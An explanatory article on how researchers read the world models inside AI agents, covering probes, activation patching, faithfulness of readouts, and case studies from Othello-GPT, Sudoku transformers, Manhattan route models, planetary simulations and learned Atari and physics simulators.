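# Reading the World Models of AI Agents across Text, Images and Actions

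## What an agent's world model is and what it means to read it faithfully

A world model is a structure inside an AI system that represents the state of the system's environment and how that state changes. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) traces the idea to 1943, before AI was a field, when the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that organisms carry "working models" of the physical world and try out actions on them before acting. An AI agent (a system that takes in observations and chooses actions) may acquire something similar as it learns from text, images or recorded behaviour, whether or not its designers planned for it.

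Researchers try to read these models for practical reasons, such as diagnosing failures. A robot that fails to pick up a cup may have misjudged where the cup was, or it may have judged correctly and moved badly, and the two faults need different repairs. But a wrong reading is hard to catch because nobody can check it against the world model directly.

### What there is to read

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of steps called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them and passes each sum through a simple function. The most common function replaces negative numbers with zero (Freeborn, 2026, *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*). Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are correct. An activation is the list of numbers a layer computes for a given input. A language model computes a separate activation at each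 layer for every word or piece of a word, so each activation belongs to a layer and a position in the text.

Some part of these activations may carry the model's current estimate of its environment, such as where the cup is or whether the door is open. That part is the latent state. A readout is any procedure that turns the latent state into something a person can check, such as a label, a sentence or a picture. Text, images and actions are modalities (kinds of input or output), and one latent state may have readouts in several of them.

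The simplest readout is a probe, a small classifier or regression that researchers train to predict one variable from a frozen network's activations. To build one for a cup's position, they would run the robot through a thousand scenes in which they know where the cup is, record the activations of one layer, and fit a formula that predicts the position from those activations. If the formula also works on new scenes, the position is decodable from that layer. Belinkov (2021) points out in *Probing Classifiers* that how well a probe predicts a variable depends on the choice of probe and its training data as well as on the network.

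Activation patching goes further by changing the computation. Researchers run the network on two inputs, copy an activation from the first run into the same place in the second, and let the remaining layers finish. If the second run's output shifts towards the first's, the copied activation affected it. A network causally uses information when altering that information inside the network changes the later output as predicted.

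A rollout is a sequence of predicted future states. The model predicts the next state from the present one, then uses that prediction to predict the state after that, and so on. An early mistake carries forward into every later prediction.

### A map or a predictor

Gupta and Pruthi (2026) observe in *Beyond World Models* that "world model" has no universally accepted definition. The two most common uses call for different evidence.

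On one of them a world model is a map that someone can read off the network by simple means. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, give the most exact version. Let $w$ be the state of the world and $\alpha$ the observation process, such as a camera, that turns it into input. Split the network at some layer, so that $f_1$ computes the activations there and $f_2$ computes the output from them. The activations contain a world model if there is a simple function $g$ for which

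$$g(f_1(\alpha(w))) = \varphi(w),$$

where $\varphi$ reduces the full world to a simplified description. Their illustration is a robot vacuum cleaner: $w$ is the real living room, $\varphi(w)$ is the robot's place on a floor plan, and $g$ recovers that place from the network's activations. In practice the two sides only need to match approximately.

The function $g$ has to be simple, which usually means linear (a weighted sum), because a sufficiently elaborate $g$ could extract almost anything that the input contained. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) gives the retina as an example. Its signals already carry information about which object a person is looking at, but extracting that information takes a lot of further processing. If a decoder did all this processing, its success would reflect the decoder more than the eye. Li and colleagues also count a world model as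 learned only if no equally simple function could have recovered it from the raw input.

They also decline to infer a world model from good behaviour. A program could predict every next position in noughts and crosses from a lookup table, and it would be odd to say that the table contains a model of the game. Their definition deliberately leaves out how actions affect the world.

That omission is exactly what the other use of the term puts at the centre. *WoW* (2025), following earlier work by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber, defines a world model as a learned representation of an environment's dynamics. Leaving aside a term for the agent's current plan, its formula is

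$$s_{t+1} = f_\theta(s_t, a_t),$$

where $s_t$ is the state at time $t$, $a_t$ the action, and $\theta$ the numbers that training adjusts. The natural evidence here is a rollout that keeps matching what actually happens. Video generators often go by the name of world models in this predictive sense, though Gupta and Pruthi set them aside, because producing plausible frames is a different matter from tracking objects and their states.

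*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* points out that the two kinds of model fail differently. A system that infers a compact and correct state may still draw it badly, and a video generator may lose track of whatever is out of view even when the futures it produces look strikingly realistic. Hidden objects matter in either case, since an agent rarely observes the whole state of its environment. It has to estimate what it can't see and correct that estimate as new observations come in.

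From here on, "world model" covers both the state of the world and how it changes. This definition is stricter than Li and colleagues', and under it, a probe that recovers the present position of every object, however precisely, establishes only half of a world model.

### Accuracy and faithfulness

A readout is accurate if it matches the world. It is faithful if it matches what the model represents and uses, even where the model is wrong. A readout can have either property without the other. Baker and colleagues consider a human or robot hand that grasps at thin air as though a solid object were there. It is reasonable to conjecture that some internal state had the effect that a real object would have had. A faithful readout of that state would falsely indicate an object, while a readout that accurately indicated empty space would not explain the grasp.

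Researchers usually train probes on scenes labelled with the true state of the world, because those are the only labels they have. This pushes probes towards accuracy, since training penalises a probe whenever it correctly reports one of the model's mistakes. AI safety researchers call a broader form of this problem "eliciting latent knowledge".

There is still a decent case for starting from accuracy. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) compares the task to interpreting a speaker of an unknown language, where the interpreter must first assume that the speaker is mostly right about obvious things before looking for errors. But the paper's own evidence shows that this starting point can be unreliable. Earlier researchers had trained probes to tell from a language model's activations whether a sentence was true, and the probes were more than 80% accurate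 on a dataset of common facts. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, even after some training on other negated sentences. The probes had detected something that coincided with truth on the original sentences but was not truth itself.

Faithfulness is harder to measure because there is no known correct explanation to compare against. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) instead proposes a practical test of whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) requires an explanation to predict the effects of interventions, which must put the network into the kinds of states its training covered. Otherwise, the test may only show how the network behaves when its normal operation is disrupted.

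Criteria like these can conflict. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that three existing measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. One measure keeps only the words that an explanation singles out and checks whether the model's output stays the same. Another deletes those words and checks whether the output changes. If either of two words is enough to produce the output, an explanation with only one of them passes the first check and fails the second. Shanklin and colleagues study explanations that pick out parts of an input, but their remedy also applies to world models. Researchers can state the claim about the network that a readout is meant to support, then choose the comparison that tests that claim.

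### Four tests

For a world model, that advice comes down to four questions about a readout and the state behind it.

If a probe can decode the state from fresh data, the information is there in a form that a probe of that type can extract. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) argues that this doesn't justify claiming that the network represents or computes the state at that layer. The most famous positive results come from networks trained on moves in the board game Othello. A negative result doesn't prove that the information is absent, because it may be present in a format that the probe can't handle.

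One way to check a readout is to compare it with readouts in other modalities. If a sentence puts the cup on the left and a drawing puts it on the right, either one of them misreports the network's state or the network holds two conflicting estimates. Disagreement is therefore much more informative than agreement, since readouts that agree may only be repeating the same source.

Patching tests whether the network causally uses the state. The result always concerns a particular output, since a network may use a piece of information to answer questions but not to move an arm. A positive result holds only for the conditions tested, and Joshi and colleagues warn against reading it as proof that this is *the* mechanism. A null result may not mean the state is unused. Li and colleagues note that in the transformer networks behind current language models, several layers may read and write the same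 information, so an effective intervention may have to change all of them at once.

One test of a world model is whether the changes it predicts match real ones. Ordinary footage makes this test too easy, because the next frame looks much like the last. In *Do Vision-Language Models Have Internal World Models?*, Gao, Pi and colleagues (2025) therefore used simulators to generate plausible wrong answers. They kept the starting state and changed the action, or the reverse, and asked vision-language models (which take images and text and answer in text) to pick the true outcome. The best model in their main comparison averaged 47.5% on these prediction tasks, far below people. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so these scores will be out of date. Perceiving the starting state correctly did little to improve the models' predictions. When the researchers kept only the cases in which a model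 had done so, for four of the models, accuracy on predicting drops, slides and collisions rose by about four percentage points at most, and on collisions it fell slightly for three of the four.

This last test measures the world model more than the readout. A faithful readout of a bad model will fail it, and should.

### A cup behind a box

In an invented example, a camera looks across a table at a box with a cup to its left. A person pushes the cup behind the box, out of the camera's view, and a robot arm has to fetch it. Researchers take three readouts from one layer of the robot's network. A probe gives the cup's position as "behind the box". A decoder produces the sentence "The cup is behind the box." An image generator draws the table from above, with the cup behind the box. All three readouts are right, but the arm reaches to the left of the box, where the cup used to be, and grasps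 nothing.

Suppose that the activations at this layer have two parts. The image part summarises the current camera frame, which shows a box and no cup. In every scene that the researchers used to train their readouts, the cup left the camera's view only by going behind the box. Whenever the box was visible and the cup was not, the cup was therefore behind the box, and all three readouts came to rely on this pattern. The memory part stores where the cup stood when the trial began. The arm's movements depend only on the memory part, which would have worked well enough in the arm's own training if most cups there stayed put. Li and colleagues describe the general case, in which one part of the activations contains a world model and the rest of the network takes its input from another part.

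The cup's position passes the decodability test, and the three modalities agree. To find out why, the researchers change the scene so that the person lifts the cup off the table. The camera again shows a box and no cup, and all three readouts again place the cup behind the box. All three come from the same camera image, so they agree even when they are wrong.

Patching shows that the memory part moves the arm. The researchers record another run, in which the cup stays in plain view to the right of the box. When they copy the image part of that run into the original one, the probe's answer changes to "right of the box", but the arm still reaches left. When they restore the original image part and copy the memory part instead, the probe's answer stays at "behind the box", but the arm reaches right.

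A probe trained on the memory part would have given "left of the box" in the original trial. That answer is wrong about the table, but anyone who had it would have predicted the miss, whereas the three accurate readouts would have led them to expect a successful grasp.

Testing the network's predictions would not have exposed the fault. Suppose the network can also generate rollouts, and that these depend on the image part. When prompted for the view after someone removes the box, it correctly generates a picture of a cup. When prompted for the result of closing the gripper to the left of the box, it correctly generates an empty gripper. The arm still goes left, because no information from the rollouts reaches the part of the network that controls the arm.

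However, if the sentence is the robot's own answer to "Where is the cup?", patching the image part changes that answer, so the robot does use the information there to answer. In that case, the sentence is a faithful readout of the state behind the robot's answers, but not of the state behind its grasp.

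## How probes recover the state of a game from a network's activations

Board games are good for testing probes on real networks because a short program can compute the true state of the board after any list of moves. This gives researchers a correct label for every position, and they can also check the network's own moves against the rules.

Much of this work uses Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board, and every move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own. The trapped discs change colour, so a square can change colour many times in a game. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, to continue lists of moves such as "A4". They gave it no information about the board, the disc colours or the rules. After training on 20 million games of random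 legal moves, its first choice of next move was illegal in only 0.01% of new positions, compared with 93% before training. Memorised games can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when the researchers removed every training game that began with one of the four possible opening moves.

A network could make legal moves by keeping an internal record of the board, or by using many rules of thumb about which moves tend to follow which. Probes were the first way to distinguish between the two.

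### Fitting a probe

Probing Othello-GPT works the same way as probing for the cup's position, but with games instead of scenes. After each move, researchers save the activation at one layer, which is a list of 512 numbers, and a separate program labels every square as black, white or empty. Li and colleagues fitted their probes on 80% of these pairs of activations and board labels and tested them on the rest.

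A linear probe for one square is

$$p(x) = \mathrm{softmax}(Wx),$$

where $x$ is the activation and $W$ is a table of 3 × 512 weights. $Wx$ is a set of three scores, one for each possible state of the square, and each score is a weighted sum of the 512 numbers. The softmax function turns scores $z_1, z_2, z_3$ into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1}+e^{z_2}+e^{z_3}}.$$

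A probe for the whole board computes three scores for each of the 64 squares, which takes 512 × 64 × 3 = 98,304 weights. The 512 weights for each score define a direction in the space of activations, and the score measures how far the activation extends in that direction.

A nonlinear probe adds a layer, $p(x) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_2x))$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The extra layer lets the probe combine the 512 numbers in ways that no single weighted sum can.

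### Black and white, or mine and yours

The best linear probe that Li and colleagues trained on Othello-GPT's activations identified the state of a board square correctly 79.6% of the time, compared with about 53% for a probe that always answered "empty". The same kind of probe reached 73.3% on a network with random, untrained weights, since even a random network's activations carry some information about which moves the players have made. Training the network had therefore added only about six points. Nonlinear probes reached 98.3% on the trained network and 74.6% on the untrained one. The researchers concluded that Othello-GPT did represent the board, but in an essentially nonlinear form.

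A year later, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a linear code in the same network by changing the labels. They called each disc "mine" or "yours", relative to the player whose turn it was, instead of black or white. A linear probe with the old labels got stuck at 75%. With the new ones it reached 99.6% at the best layer, on 1,000 games that it hadn't seen. (Their own untrained network scored only 34% to 37%, lower than a constant answer of "empty" should, so the baselines from 2022 are the safer comparison.)

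The earlier linear probes failed because the researchers had labelled the pieces as black or white. Suppose one direction in the activations means "mine". On odd-numbered moves "mine" is black, and on even-numbered moves it is white. To report the colour, a probe would have to switch how it reads that direction from one move to the next. A linear probe can't do this with its one fixed set of weights, but a probe with a hidden layer can, which is why the nonlinear probes succeeded.

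### Editing the board

Both teams also checked whether the network uses the board that their probes had found. Li and colleagues took a partly played game, chose one square, and adjusted the activation in small steps until the nonlinear probe reported a different disc there:

$$x' \leftarrow x - \alpha \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(p(x), B')}{\partial x}.$$

Here $B'$ is the edited board, $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the probe's output is from $B'$, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. The step is like one used to train a probe, except that it changes the activation and keeps the probe fixed. The edit had to cover several consecutive layers, as edits to transformers often do.

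The researchers then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board, counting every illegal move predicted and every legal move missed. Over 1,000 cases, the average was 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it. In a second set of 1,000, the edited boards were ones that no legal game can reach, and the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The second result is more impressive because the network could not have seen those boards in training, yet its predictions still followed the rules.

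Nanda and colleagues got the same effect more simply by adding the probe's direction for "mine" or "yours" to the activation at each layer, which reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. Adding the "empty" direction erased a disc, with an average of 0.02 errors.

By this measure, Othello-GPT causally uses the board that the probes decode, but it may not always depend on it. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the network sometimes computed the right set of legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where the full board became decodable. This became more common as the board filled up. They suspect that simpler shortcuts work once few squares are empty. Edits to the board representation still changed the network's moves late in the game, so it probably has more than one way to compute legal moves.

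### Rows, columns and boxes

The obvious unit to probe in Othello is the square, but a Sudoku probe could instead target a group of cells, because the rules require each digit to appear exactly once in every row, column and 3-by-3 box. Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, trained an eight-layer transformer on step-by-step solutions to 2.7 million puzzles, and it completely solved 97.5% of new puzzles. They then probed the activation at the point where the list of given digits ends and the solving begins.

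Probes for the digit in each cell never got above 80% accuracy. A second set of probes tested whether a row, column or box already contained a given digit, such as whether row 4 contained a 7. These 243 probes, one for each digit in each of the 27 rows, columns and boxes, made no mistakes in the middle layers.

Probes for which digits could still go in a given cell were also perfect in the middle layers, but their directions overlapped. For a given digit, the similarity between the directions for two cells was about 0.33 if the cells shared only a row, column or box, about 0.65 if they shared both a box and a row or column, and close to zero if they shared nothing. We would expect this if the network stored facts about rows, columns and boxes and combined three of them to represent each cell's options, since a digit can go in an empty cell only if it is absent from the cell's row, column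 and box. The same facts don't determine what is already in a cell, because its row, column and box can each contain a 7 without the cell itself containing one.

The probes read one position in the sequence, but a transformer can also attend to the earlier positions where the given digits appear. The 80% figure therefore doesn't mean that the network lacks information about the other fifth of the cells.

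To test whether the network uses these components to choose moves, Kniazev and Fijalkow took 300 puzzles and copied three components of the activation from just after a digit was placed to just before, so that the digit seemed to be in that row, column and box already. A network that relies on these components should then stop proposing the move. Its top choice did change in 99% of cases. But the same edit at the first layer changed the top choice in 98.7% of cases, and Kniazev and Fijalkow report that this code forms well after that layer. Perhaps any large enough disturbance would have changed the top choice. The score of the original move is more informative, because it fell by about 25 points at the most effective layer and by 14 at the first.

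Another of their experiments is more convincing because it includes a comparison. One attention head (a component that carries information between positions) mostly read from columns 4 to 6. When the researchers replaced its output with its average value, illegal placements in those columns gained 1.43 points on average, while those in other columns lost 0.17. So the head was suppressing illegal moves only in the columns it mostly read from.

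The study also shows that a probe's low accuracy can be misleading. Probes fitted at the start of the solving process fell towards zero accuracy as the grid filled up, but they could still rank digits that were present above absent ones almost perfectly. Their accuracy fell only because the cut-off between "yes" and "no" had been set on much emptier grids.

### What a high score can hide

A powerful enough probe may compute the state of the game itself instead of reading it from the network's activations. If the activations contain a usable record of the moves, a large probe could in principle learn the rules of Othello and replay the game. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) cites a warning to this effect from a 2019 paper by Hewitt and Liang, who proposed control tasks as a check. In a control task, researchers train the same kind of probe on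 arbitrary labels unrelated to the network's training. If the probe does nearly as well on these as on the real labels, its success on the real ones is little evidence that the network represents the state of the game.

Untrained networks provide a related check. On the untrained Othello network, the nonlinear probe beat the linear one by only about a point, so it could not compute the board from a random transformation of the moves. But a trained network might store the moves in a more orderly form than an untrained one, and the probe might then compute the last steps itself. The edits are stronger evidence against this possibility, because the network's later layers used the edited board as the current position.

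Labels taken from the true state push probes towards accuracy, and the problem this causes is harder to detect in Othello-GPT. The model's first choice of move is illegal only once in 10,000 times, so the board it encodes presumably matches the true board nearly all the time on anything that matters for the next move. A probe that is right about one board will therefore look right about the other. Even an accuracy of 99.6% leaves about one wrong square in every four boards, and the score doesn't show whether the probe or the network made the mistake.

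Positions where the network makes a mistake can show whether a probe has recovered the board state that guides the network's moves or only the true one. Suppose the network proposes an illegal move at D3 that would have been legal if the disc at D4 were white. If the probe reports a white disc at D4, it has probably recovered the mistake behind the move. If it correctly reports a black disc, it is more accurate but less useful, because either it has found information that didn't guide the move or the mistake arose in a later layer. We would learn more about the probe's faithfulness from a few hundred such positions than from another million where the network is correct. Li and colleagues' version of Othello-GPT trained on championship games would supply plenty, since 5.17% of its first choices are illegal.

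The editing experiments partly test whether a probe can detect errors in the network's encoding of the board. They create a mismatch between the true board and the encoded one, and the network's moves follow the encoded one. But the researchers introduced those errors by changing activations along the probe's own directions. The network clearly responds to these directions, but this doesn't show that the probe would detect a mistake the network made by itself.

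*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence about natural mistakes. The researchers took networks that had learned to predict Othello moves and trained them further to output the board. Many of the boards were wrong, but they often allowed exactly the same next moves as the true board, so the networks had recovered enough of the board to determine the legal moves. A score that counts correct squares doesn't capture this pattern because it treats all errors alike. The extra training complicates the result because it may have changed what the networks represented.

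### Two routes to the same corner

Legal moves are weaker evidence of a world model than they seem. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a version of Connect Four with columns 1,000 spaces high, where play continues until the board is full. A program that picks one of the seven columns at random, without using any information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because a move is illegal only when its column is full.

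Their tests therefore use whole sequences of moves, and apply to any world with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. Let $L(q)$ be the set of sequences that the rules allow from state $q$. The test for what they call compression uses two histories that lead to the same state. A network with the right world model should allow the same continuations after both. The test for distinction uses histories that lead to different states $q_1$ and $q_2$. Some sequence belongs to only one of $L(q_1)$ and $L(q_2)$, and the network should allow it only after the matching history. In practice, a network "allows" a sequence if it gives every step a probability above 1%.

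The researchers applied the tests to transformers trained on turn-by-turn directions through Manhattan, using a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They took the start and end points from real taxi rides and generated the routes in three ways: as shortest paths, as shortest paths with street lengths randomly changed to imitate traffic, and as random walks.

| Training routes | Legal next turns | Linear probe finds the intersection | Compression (precision) | Distinction (precision) | Distinction (recall) |
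|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | about 100% | 91% | 10% | 35% | 20% |
| Shortest paths with traffic | about 100% | 92% | 5% | 37% | 24% |
| Random walks | about 100% | 99% | 50% | 99% | 100% |

Of the differences a network draws between two histories, precision is the share that are real. Recall is the share of the real differences that the network draws. All three networks look excellent on the two older measures, whereas a probe on an untrained transformer found the intersection only 10% of the time. But the three networks often allowed different onward routes from the same intersection, depending on the route taken to reach it. The random-walk network's compression was perfect when the test covered only the next turn but fell to 50% with longer continuations.

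These tests are strict because a single disagreement among the 30 continuations drawn for each pair of histories was enough to fail the pair. The histories were also random walks, which were unfamiliar to the networks trained only on shortest paths, and this may explain some of their very low scores. It can't explain why the network trained on random walks still failed half the time.

Two further experiments suggest that the failures matter. The researchers reconstructed the street map implied by the random-walk network's routes, and found streets running in impossible directions and crossing over others. A map reconstructed from correct routes, with random errors added at the network's error rate, was much closer to Manhattan. They also forced detours by replacing some of the networks' turns with other legal ones. The shortest-path network produced a valid route 99% of the time with no detours,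 69% with a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, and 8% with a 10% chance. The random-walk network still produced a valid route 97% of the time when half of its turns were detours.

The Othello-GPT trained on random games, which Nanda and colleagues probed, scored 98% or higher on all three measures. The championship version scored 0% on compression, although nonlinear probes had recovered its board with over 90% accuracy. That score may slightly understate what the network learned, because experts who reach the same position by different openings may go on to play differently, and a network that imitates them would learn to do so too. But the championship network also did poorly on detours. Replacing 1% of its moves reduced the share of valid games from 100% to 66%, and a difference in playing style wouldn't produce illegal moves.

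A probe can identify the current intersection from activations that also contain information about the route taken, and the network's next turns may depend on both. The probe's score stays high because it has learned to ignore the route information.

### Applying the state to something new

Vafa and colleagues (2025) ask whether a network draws on its world model when it learns a new task. A few examples can always be generalised in many ways, and a learner's inductive bias is its tendency to favour some of those ways over others. If a network has learned the Othello board, then after a little training on a new property of boards, it should give the same answer for any two lists of moves that lead to the same board.

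To measure this, the researchers assigned a random 0 or 1 to each board, trained the network further on 100 labelled examples, and recorded its answers on other games. They repeated this with 100 sets of labels. Write $\phi(x)$ for the board that follows from moves $x$, and $\hat m_D(x)$ for the network's answer after training on dataset $D$. The two scores are based on

$$\text{R-IB} = \Pr\left[\hat m_D(x) = \hat m_D(x') \mid \phi(x) = \phi(x')\right],$$

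$$\text{D-IB} = 1 - \Pr\left[\hat m_D(x) = \hat m_D(x') \mid \phi(x) \neq \phi(x')\right].$$

The first measure is higher when the network treats identical boards alike, and the second is lower when it treats different boards alike. On the reported scale, 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than an uninformative model.

A transformer trained to predict Othello moves scored 0.70 and 0.62, while the same transformer without that training scored 0.71 and 0.84. The training therefore did not help the first score and lowered the second. In four other kinds of network, it raised the first score and lowered the second. All of the networks tended to confuse boards with the same legal next moves, which fits with the wrong boards described earlier. In a much simpler world, a line with five positions, learning to predict moves raised both scores for most of the networks.

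In the paper's best-known experiment, the researchers trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems until it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly ($R^2$ above 0.9999). They then trained it a little further to output the gravitational force on each planet, which Newton's law gives as $F \propto m_1m_2/r^2$ for masses $m_1$ and $m_2$ at distance $r$. Its force predictions were poor. The researchers searched for the formula that best fitted these predictions in each of five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, including $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$. When they used the predictions of a simple model with access to the true masses, positions and velocities, they got the correct law every time.

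### Whether the test destroys what it looks for

Internò and colleagues object that further training changes the network being examined. They repeated the planet experiment, but before any further training they also fitted a linear probe for force to the network's activations. On 50 test sets from outside the training range, the probe's predictions correlated at 0.91 with the true force. After they retrained the whole network to output forces, the correlation was 0.05. A linear probe on the raw coordinates reached only 0.45, so the original network had made the force much easier to extract.

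They traced the loss to the deeper layers. Among the neurons that changed most, the best correlations with a planet's speed and its distance from the star fell by about 0.15, while those with mass did not change. They attribute the loss to retraining data that were too narrow. Every example had a star of the same mass, and the network could do well on them by discarding what it had learned about motion.

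Retraining can also overstate what the original network had learned. None of the networks that the team trained on simulated supernovae learned to predict the explosions well, and linear probes for the energy of the gas reached correlations of about 0.2 at best. After full retraining the correlation was 0.71, because the network learned about the energy during the test itself.

This is a strong case against using retraining to find out what a network already represents. It is a weaker reply to Vafa and colleagues, who asked how the network would handle a new task. If a few examples can erase the force code, the network isn't disposed to build on it, which is roughly what they claimed. Narrow data can't fully explain the results either. That explanation fits the experiment on our own solar system, but the strange formulas came from a larger experiment, with thousands of simulated systems whose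 stars varied tenfold in mass.

A correlation of 0.91 does not show that the network has learned Newton's law. To predict orbits accurately, a network has to track how each planet's velocity is changing, and that change is proportional to the force divided by the planet's mass. The network could do this with a patchwork of local rules, and the force would still be decodable. Internò and colleagues searched for a formula that fits the probe's outputs and found one with a $1/r^2$ term plus a leftover term that depends on distance and mass. But their main experiments decode the force without altering it, so they lack the kind of test that worked for Othello. Here, that test would mean changing the encoded force partway through a prediction and checking whether the planet's predicted path changes to match.

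## Learned simulators: what the agent knows now and what it imagines next

Othello-GPT learned to predict moves, and researchers had to work out afterwards whether it contained anything like a model of the board. Some agents are built with a world model, a network that learns to predict what each action will lead to. They use its predictions to choose actions or to learn how to choose them. Researchers can compare such an agent's estimate of the present, which new observations keep correcting, with its predictions of the future, which it makes without new observations.

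### One state, computed in two ways

DreamerV3, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues introduced in 2023, is a well-known agent of this kind. It learns by trial and error from rewards. Its latent state has two parts: $h_t$, a running memory, and $z_t$, a summary of the present moment that the model draws at random from a probability distribution. *When in Doubt, Think Slow* (2024) sets out the three formulas that update them:

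$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}), \qquad z_t \sim q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t), \qquad \hat z_t \sim p(\hat z_t \mid h_t).$$

Here $a_{t-1}$ is the last action and $x_t$ is the current observation, such as a camera image. The function $f$ updates the memory. If there is a new image, the encoder $q$ combines it with the memory to produce the posterior state. Otherwise, the predictor $p$ predicts $z_t$ from the memory alone, which gives the prior state. The names come from statistics, where a prior is an estimate made before seeing the evidence and a posterior is the estimate afterwards.

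In an imagined rollout, the model feeds each guess $\hat z_t$ back into $f$ with a possible action, so every state in the rollout is a prior state. Suppose a robot watches a cup slide across a table and slightly misjudges its speed. As long as the camera is on, each new image corrects the robot's estimate of the cup's position, but in a rollout the error keeps growing.

During training, the model learns to reconstruct each image from its latent state and to predict the reward. The training objective also pulls the prior and posterior distributions together. *MuDreamer* (2024) explains that this encourages the model to learn an accurate prior. But the objective gives no special weight to the facts that matter most for a task, so a small obstacle on the road may contribute very little to the objective.

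Agents use imagined rollouts in two main ways, which the survey *World Models* (2026) calls planning and policy learning. A planner imagines the results of many action sequences, scores them and acts on the best one. Dreamer instead trains a policy, a network that picks actions, entirely inside imagined rollouts, and the trained policy then acts from the posterior state. This can greatly reduce the experience an agent needs in the environment. In *Dream to Control* (2019), the original Dreamer averaged 823 points on 20 control tasks after 5 million environment steps, while a strong agent without a world model averaged 786 after 100 million. Errors in imagination can mislead a planner at every decision, whereas they affect Dreamer through what its policy learned.

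### Probing two Atari simulators

Probes can read the present state of learned simulators, much as they do with Othello-GPT. In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang (2026) fitted probes to two models of the Atari games Breakout and Pong. IRIS turns each image into 16 tokens, arranged in a 4-by-4 grid, and predicts the next tokens with a transformer. DIAMOND generates the next image by diffusion, starting from random noise and removing it in steps. Zhang took 10,000 frames from each game and read the true positions of the ball and paddle from the game's memory.

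The probes' scores are values of

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar y)^2},$$

where $y_i$ is the true value, $\hat y_i$ the probe's prediction and $\bar y$ the average of the true values. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always answers with the average scores 0. There is no lower limit. If a probe's squared errors add up to three times as much as those of the constant guess, it scores −2. A negative $R^2$ therefore means that guessing the average would have been more accurate than using the probe.

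In Breakout, the best linear probes scored 0.85 on IRIS and 0.81 on DIAMOND for the ball's horizontal position, and 0.58 and 0.57 for its vertical position. They recovered the paddle's position and the game score almost perfectly, but so did a linear probe on the raw pixels, so these results are weak evidence of what the models learned. The results for the ball are stronger evidence, because the raw-pixel probe scored −1.31 for the ball's horizontal position. In Pong, which has a simpler screen, the best linear scores for the ball were 0.97 and 0.98.

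In IRIS, most of the information about the ball's position comes from the component that turns images into tokens. Probes of that component scored 0.83 for horizontal position, and the transformer added only 0.02. Zhang suggests that the transformer specialises in how things move, which probes on single frames can't test. In DIAMOND, the choice of layer mattered much more. A linear probe scored 0.81 at the network's bottleneck (its most compressed layer) but −0.27 at a later layer, where a nonlinear probe scored 0.91.

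Zhang also pushed the activations in one layer of IRIS along the probes' directions and measured how much the predicted probabilities of the next tokens changed. Larger pushes caused larger changes, with correlations of at least 0.96, and Zhang concludes that the model uses these directions. This is much weaker evidence than the edits to Othello-GPT. A bigger push in almost any direction will tend to change the output more, and Zhang reports no comparison with random directions. Zhang also measured only the size of the change, whereas the edits to Othello-GPT were shown to make its moves legal on the edited board. Equivalent evidence for IRIS would be that pushing the ball's code to the left moves the ball further left in the next predicted frame.

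### Three gates for an imagined action

Zhang's probes read activations that the models computed from real frames. A planner also needs the model to predict how each possible action would change the situation. Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, tests these two abilities separately. The audit starts with one variable, such as a runner's speed, and a fixed number of time steps. It then has three gates:

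1. A linear probe must recover the variable's current value from the model's encodings of real observations that were not in its training data.
2. The same actions take place in the real environment, the model encodes the outcome, and a probe must detect how much each action changed the variable.
3. The model imagines those actions from the same starting state, and the probe reads their effects from the imagined outcome. Vakalis compares these readings with the real effects, with a guess that the actions do nothing, and with the probe's readings of the real outcome.

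"Real" here means the physics simulator that the model learned from. The order matters because a bad reading can have more than one cause. If a probe can't detect speed in the encodings of real frames, its failure on imagined frames doesn't show that the model imagined the wrong speed. A model that fails either of the first two gates is therefore not judged on its imagination.

Vakalis tested three separately trained copies of LeWorldModel, which learns to predict video without rewards, on Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. The probe estimated the runner's torso speed, and the actions lasted five steps. For current speed, the probe scored an $R^2$ of 0.58 to 0.61. For the real effects of actions, it scored 0.13 to 0.20, which was low but enough to pass. For the imagined effects, the three copies scored −5.65, −3.36 and −6.33.

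Vakalis interprets a negative score for effects to mean that the model's predictions are worse than assuming the actions do nothing. At −5.65, the sum of squared errors is 6.65 times what that assumption would give, so the typical error is about 2.6 times as large.

LeWorldModel did respond to the actions. Vakalis compared the whole change in its imagined activations with the change in the encodings of real frames. Their cosine similarity was between 0.85 and 0.89, where 1 means the two changes point in the same direction and 0 means they are unrelated. But the part of the change that the speed probe reads was almost unrelated to the real effect on speed, and 1.7 to 2.6 times too large. Vakalis calls this rotation with excess gain.

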